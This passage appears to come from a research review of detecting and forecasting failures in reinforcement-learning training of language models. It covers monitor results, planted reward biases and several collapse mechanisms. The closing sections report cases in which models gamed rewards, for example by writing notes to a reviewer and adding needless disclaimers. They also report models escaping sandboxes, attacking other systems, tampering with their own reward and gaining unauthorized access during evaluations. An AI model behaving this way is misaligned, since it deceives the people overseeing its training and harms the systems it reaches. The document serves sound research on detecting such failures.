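All four forecasters did much worse on reinforcement learning than on the loss curves, which come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where progress is smoother. In reinforcement learning, Gemini tended to forecast that the reward would keep improving, so its forecasts would be especially unhelpful for detecting a stall. The best forecaster's skill was only 0.33 when it saw the curve alone, and it did better when given information about the experiment.

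Training a forecaster on past runs didn't solve the problem. A 9-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 918 runs had a skill of −0.08 on reinforcement learning, and a version trained on 8,727 runs had a skill of −0.64. Most of the extra runs were pretraining runs, so that version probably learned to predict smoother progress than reinforcement-learning runs show. A later version with a different training recipe reached 0.22 on a separate set of reinforcement-learning runs.

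Another experiment tested whether a monitor could pick out runs that were about to fail. The researchers chose 100 runs that had a collapse in reward, a jump in loss that didn't recover, invalid numerical values or a sudden increase in KL divergence from the reference model. They matched each failed run with two healthy runs from the same project. This comparison is fairer than Wang's because a monitor can't succeed just by recognizing which project a run belongs to.

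Each monitor saw a stretch of the log that ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned run before the failure. In a 150-step run, these leads would be 3, 7.5 and 15 steps. The monitors had the following AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees, a statistical classifier using features of the curves | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
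| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The best monitors beat chance, but not by enough to support reliable decisions about individual runs. The boosted trees did about as well as the language models, so knowing the settings and reading the code gave little advantage. For reward collapses, the best numerical detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.53 as the lead increased from zero to 30% of the run.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the monitors as alarms. Each monitor could check a run up to four times and raise at most one alarm, with thresholds that allowed about one false alarm per five healthy runs. The boosted trees detected 41% of the failures (95% interval, 32% to 51%), and the language models detected 22% to 36%. A threshold on KL divergence detected 51%, but the researchers excluded it from the comparison because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures.

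If 10% of runs fail, only about 18% of the boosted trees' alarms would be correct. Stopping a run at every alarm would also waste compute in most settings. On average, the alarms saved 20% of the planned training for each failed run and lost 17% for each healthy one, so stopping would save compute overall only if more than about 46% of runs failed. This calculation covers only compute, and an operator could use the alarm to inspect a run instead of stopping it.

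These figures are compatible with Wang's three detections out of three, although they look much worse. Wang's interval extends down to 29%, well below the boosted trees' 41%. Wang's rule also targets one type of collapse, while the monitors in the larger study had to cover several kinds of failure and several kinds of training. The larger study shows how difficult forecasting is, but it doesn't test the two factors, because none of its results isolates within-group reward variance or hackability.

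### Planting an exploit to date its onset

Testing a forecast of reward hacking requires knowing when the hacking began. This is difficult with a language model as judge, because nobody has a perfect measure of the answers' quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a known bias in the reward. Their training environment, CHERRL, has one judge that scores an answer's quality and another that checks for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words:

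proxy reward = quality score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The researchers date the onset of hacking from two measurements: the average gap between the proxy reward and the quality score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. For each of twelve pairs of thresholds, they find the first step at which both smoothed measurements reach their thresholds. The most common of these steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give its range. An alarm based on either measurement would have an unfair advantage in this test, because both are part of the definition of onset.

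They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model with four planted features on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The three hacked runs on the instruction dataset had these onsets:

| Planted feature | Reference onset | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 115 to 161 |
| A particular output format | Step 301 | 301 to 443 |
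| Self-praise | Step 478 | 478 to 492 |

An alarm's lead time depends on which date in the range is used. In the format run, an alarm at step 350 would be 49 steps late against the earliest date and 93 steps early against the latest. Scoring against only one date would hide this uncertainty.

The quality score comes from a language model that may be biased, so the researchers also tested the models' ability separately. On an instruction-following benchmark, the three hacked models scored between 23.7% and 27.3%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without a planted bias. The original model scored 31.7%, so the hacking seems to have damaged the models' ability, or at least cancelled the benefit of training.

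The bonus was 0.5 in every run, yet hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so the size of the bonus can't explain the timing. Wang, Hao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. They calculated an odds ratio for each feature, dividing the odds that it appeared in a successful answer by the odds that it appeared in an unsuccessful one. Self-praise on the instruction dataset had a ratio of 0.53, so it was more common in unsuccessful answers, and it was the last feature to take hold. The use of particular words had a ratio of 1.09 and took hold much sooner.

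Across the six hacked runs, the odds ratio and the onset have a rank correlation of −0.83. The proposed explanation is that ordinary learning makes a feature more common if it tends to accompany good answers, which helps the policy discover the bonus. The ratio is a promising early signal because it uses only data from before the onset. But the researchers found the pattern in the same six runs that support it, with one run for each combination of feature and dataset. A stronger test would apply the ratio to new runs, including runs without hacking, and check whether the ratio improves on a forecast from the feature's initial frequency, which is part of exposure.

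Once it began, the format bias also spread more slowly than the others. When asked directly to produce each feature, the original model succeeded in 66% of 300 attempts for the format and in at least 95% for the others. An operator could run this check before training, although only one hacked run supports using it as a forecast.

CHERRL would also be well suited to testing the variance criterion. The quality score and the bonus enter the reward separately, so a trainer could log how much of the within-group spread comes from each. A researcher could then use some planted features to choose a threshold for the bonus's share and test that threshold on others, counting any alarm in a run without hacking as a false alarm.

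## Failures that the two predictors miss

Reward variance and hackability are both properties of the reward, so they can predict only failures caused by the reward. Some runs fail because of an extra training objective, or because the trainer gives tokens the wrong weight in an update. In other runs, the policy learns to exploit the reward without becoming unstable.

### An extra objective outside the reward

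Wang also used the prediction task without rewarding predictions. Alongside GRPO, Wang trained the model to reproduce the correct description of the next observation, as in ordinary supervised training. This extra objective, an auxiliary loss, had a weight of 0.1. Because it never entered the reward, it added nothing to the spread of rewards within a group, and std normalization couldn't magnify it. It also gave the policy no prediction reward to exploit.

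With the 4-billion-parameter model, all ten completed ALFWorld runs of this kind stayed healthy. The three that used correct descriptions scored 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% on 140 games, while baselines with the same seeds scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%. The content of the descriptions doesn't explain the gain, because four runs trained on shuffled descriptions or random words scored between 67.9% and 87.1%.

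The same recipe was much less reliable with the 8-billion-parameter model. A dash means that Wang reported no test on 140 games.

| Run | Last six checks | 140 games | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions, seed 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | No successes from about step 20 to the end |
| Correct descriptions, seed 42 | 72.4% | 85.0% | No successes at steps 20 to 30, then recovery |
| Correct descriptions, seed 96 | 0.0% | – | Reached 71.9%, then fell to zero around step 85 |
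| Correct descriptions, half weight | 65.1% | – | Healthy |
| Shuffled descriptions | 78.6% | 79.3% | Healthy |
| Predictions requested but not trained | 47.4% | 52.1% | Healthy |
| Baseline | 32.8% | 45.0% | Healthy |

Wang's explanation is that the auxiliary loss kept changing the parameters while the task provided no signal. In the run with seed 0, every response in every group eventually failed, so task success no longer created any differences in reward. Entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, and the average response shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Lost reward variance may have contributed to this collapse, but it can't easily explain the run with seed 96. That run began to decline at a success rate near 72%, when few groups of four would have failed entirely, so the task should still have been providing a signal.

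A warning would have been hard to act on, because warning signs also appeared in runs that did well. Responses shrank and entropy fell in the run with seed 0, but entropy fell almost as low in one of the healthy 4-billion-parameter runs. The run with seed 42 had three consecutive checks without a success, and an operator might have stopped it at step 30, but it became the best of the three runs and went on to solve 85% of the test games.

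Wang says the Dark Room alarm can't detect these collapses because episode length never settled at the 50-step limit. This is puzzling because unsuccessful episodes ran to that limit in the collapses caused by the prediction reward, and Wang doesn't explain how episodes could fail sooner here.

Wang suspects that the combination of correct descriptions and full weight caused collapse, since the run with shuffled descriptions and the run with half weight both survived. But if every run had a two-thirds chance of collapse, both would survive 11% of the time. Wang advises training models of this size with two seeds and considering halving the weight, which is reasonable even if the suspected cause is wrong.

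### Two programs that disagree about probabilities

Most trainers use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute updates. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to this because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones.

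Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied the problem in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check on a mathematics answer.) For each token they calculated:

ρ = probability in the training program / probability in the program that generated the token

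If the programs agreed exactly, ρ would always be 1. The researchers define the mismatch at a training step as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens. If ρ were 0.9 for half of the tokens and 1.1 for the other half, the mismatch would be 0.1.

The trainer copies the new parameters to the generating program at every step, so the mismatch might be expected to stay about the same. Instead, it grew during training. Dong and colleagues trace this growth to an error in the objective. Let X be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective, which includes its advantage. The trainer should average X over tokens drawn from the training program's probabilities, but the other program generated the rollouts. This multiplies each contribution by 1/ρ, which has an average of 1, so:

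actual objective ≈ intended objective + sum over tokens of Cov(X, 1/ρ)

Updates can increase the covariance term without helping the policy solve more problems, and such updates may move the parameters to values where the two programs disagree more. The researchers call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, in which the scorer accepts bad answers, it can occur even when the scorer is right about every answer, because the error arises when the trainer weights the tokens. Searching the scorer for loopholes would therefore find nothing, and the rewards in a group could vary normally.

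The researchers tested the explanation by adding truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by ρ, up to a cap. This corrects the objective but leaves both programs' arithmetic unchanged. With the correction, the mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy declined more slowly and validation scores improved. The mismatch still grew somewhat, so the correction didn't remove every cause.

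Clipping also changes token weights, since it drops some tokens from the update. Dong and colleagues compared three upper limits on how much a token's probability could rise, and the mismatch grew faster with stricter clipping. Yet after 400 parameter updates, only 0.13% of tokens were clipped under the weakest clipping and 0.35% under the strongest. GSPO, a related method that clips whole rollouts, had a clipping rate of 8.5% at the same point, and its mismatch didn't grow abnormally. The amount of clipping therefore can't be the whole explanation. Uneven weighting of tokens within a rollout is a more plausible cause, although GSPO differs from GRPO in other ways too.

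The mismatch is the obvious signal to monitor. An operator who applies the correction already has both probabilities for every token, so logging their ratio takes little extra work. The normal level of mismatch depends on the hardware and software, so a rising trend is more informative than a fixed limit.

### Extreme weights after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes another problem with update weights, in agents that use external tools. Microsoft calls it variance amplification, referring to variance in the gradient estimate rather than in the rewards.

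A tool can return text unlike anything the model would write, and the model's next words may then be very improbable under a reference policy. According to Microsoft, this makes the gradient noisier because:

variance of the gradient ∝ average of (π_θ / π_ref)²

Here π_θ is a token's probability under the policy in training, and π_ref is its probability under the reference policy. Suppose 1% of tokens have a ratio of 20 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The average squared ratio is then about 5 instead of 1, but the average logarithm of the ratio is only 0.03, so a dashboard that shows only the average logarithm would show very little change.

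Splitting the data by context reveals the problem. If 10% of tokens come after tool calls, and one in ten of those is extreme while no other tokens are, the 95th percentile of the log-ratio is 0 across all tokens but 3.0 after tool calls. Microsoft also tracks the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give an equally precise estimate. In this example, 1,000 tokens would count as about 284.

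In small experiments with an open model, Microsoft found that the 95th percentile rose steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell elsewhere. Loss, reward and entropy showed no matching spike. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise. Microsoft says it had seen the same failure in long production runs.

This is thin evidence for an early warning. The post doesn't say how many runs showed the pattern, how often it led to a collapse or how long that took. It also doesn't define the reference policy, on which the formula depends. PPO and GRPO divide by a token's probability under the policy that generated it, and a policy rarely samples tokens to which it assigns extremely low probability. A frozen reference model could easily assign tiny probabilities to the sampled tokens, but it usually affects the update only through the KL penalty. Splitting the metrics by context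 is still worth doing because it takes little extra work, and Hugging Face has added Microsoft's monitoring toolkit to TRL.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In label-free training, the trainer doesn't have the correct answers. A common substitute is majority voting, where the model answers a problem several times and every rollout that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

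*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with training on correct answers, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At first, majority voting did at least as well on three mathematics benchmarks. Later, its reward kept rising while the benchmark scores and the accuracy of the rewards fell. The researchers also tuned four settings across five rewards based on agreement among the model's answers or on its confidence. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. The symptoms depended on the reward. Rewarding high-probability answers tended to produce very short ones, while rewarding low entropy often produced repetitive padding.

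The researchers argue that the reward strengthens whatever preference the model already has. With a KL penalty of weight β, an optimal update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1, an answer with a 40% share would rise to 64% after one such update and 83% after two. Real updates increase the share by less. Training therefore helps when the majority answer is right and reinforces the error when it is wrong. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

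This account treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why the number of problems matters. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held for all three seeds. Each step used 32 problems, so each problem in the smallest set appeared 600 times, while each problem in the 512-problem set appeared about 38 times. Heavy repetition therefore did not cause the collapse.

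Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems influence one another through shared parameters. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them are:

z_i = u_i + λv

The term u_i belongs to problem i alone. The term v affects every problem, like a general preference for one answer, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Training pushes each u_i toward that problem's own majority answer. With N problems, each u_i gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v collects the signal from all of them. If half the problems favour each answer, their effects on v cancel apart from a small random imbalance. That imbalance grows while the problems are still undecided, and having more problems keeps them undecided for longer. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number:

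N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the initial imbalance and a is the initial confidence, measured as the size of the log-odds. F(a) is the speed at which a problem with that confidence sharpens, and F* is the highest such speed. In Ding's simulations with three answers per problem, collapse began when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, this threshold corresponds to about 500 problems if each problem's favoured answer starts with a 62% share, and about 4,500 if it starts with 73%. Above 79%, small imbalances shrink, so the model predicts no collapse however many problems there are.

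Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence that the direction caused collapse in that network. Forecasts calculated from the initial network ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often collapse would occur. They were right no more often than a forecast that every run would collapse.

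He, Zuo and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking, and it fits the formal definition because agreement can rise while accuracy falls. But the reward is equally hackable with 32 problems and with 512, since a policy that always gives the same answer would earn the maximum reward on either set. Ordinary updates lead the policy to this exploit gradually, so it doesn't have to find it by chance. Majority voting is best seen as a hackable reward, but collapse also depends on how the problems are coupled, so hackability alone would not distinguish the stable runs from the unstable ones.

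Reward variance would also miss this failure, because it falls to zero as the rollouts come to agree, whether or not they are right. This happened both in the runs that collapsed and with 32 problems, where agreement approached 100% and accuracy stayed high.

Checking the majority answers on a small labelled sample would give a more useful warning. An operator without labels could log how often the same final answer appears across different problems, which would reveal the most extreme form of collapse. Other forms could escape this check. When Ding rewarded the Transformer for varying its answers across the batch, the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

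### Reward hacking that leaves training stable

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the tasks and their scorers to keep the model from learning it again.

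These signs came from what the model wrote. The post doesn't mention a collapse or give figures for reward spread, so it's unclear whether any training metric had changed. A simple example shows why the metrics might have looked healthy. Suppose honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and an exploit always passes the scorer without doing the task. As the exploit replaces honest attempts in groups of eight, the expected figures are:

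| Rollouts using the exploit | Rollouts that pass | Real successes | Within-group variance | Groups with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 0.210 | 2% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 0.184 | 6% |
| 90% | 94% | 4% | 0.049 | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

By the time half of the rollouts exploit the reward, real success has halved but the variance has barely changed. Once all of them do, their rewards are equal and the policy gradient vanishes, so the logs look like those of a policy that has learned the task.

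Fixing the scorer at that stage might not help. All eight rollouts would fail instead of passing, so their rewards would still be equal and the update would not favour honest attempts. Hacking fell sharply when Beigi and colleagues corrected their flawed tests, but 60% of rollouts at the time were not hacks. Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this problem if honest attempts are still common there.

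With a graded reward, the variance might not fall. If each extra disclaimer raised the reward, rollouts with different numbers of disclaimers would still receive different rewards after every rollout in the group had started exploiting the reward.

Anthropic responded more broadly by examining its environments. By spring, it was creating them faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share with exploitable rewards may have been much smaller. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

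An audit like this assesses hackability, but hackability can lead to failures other than instability. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. An alarm for stalls and collapses could easily have classed the training run as healthy, since it produced a model capable of long and complicated attacks.

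Tests after training can miss the problem as well. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.
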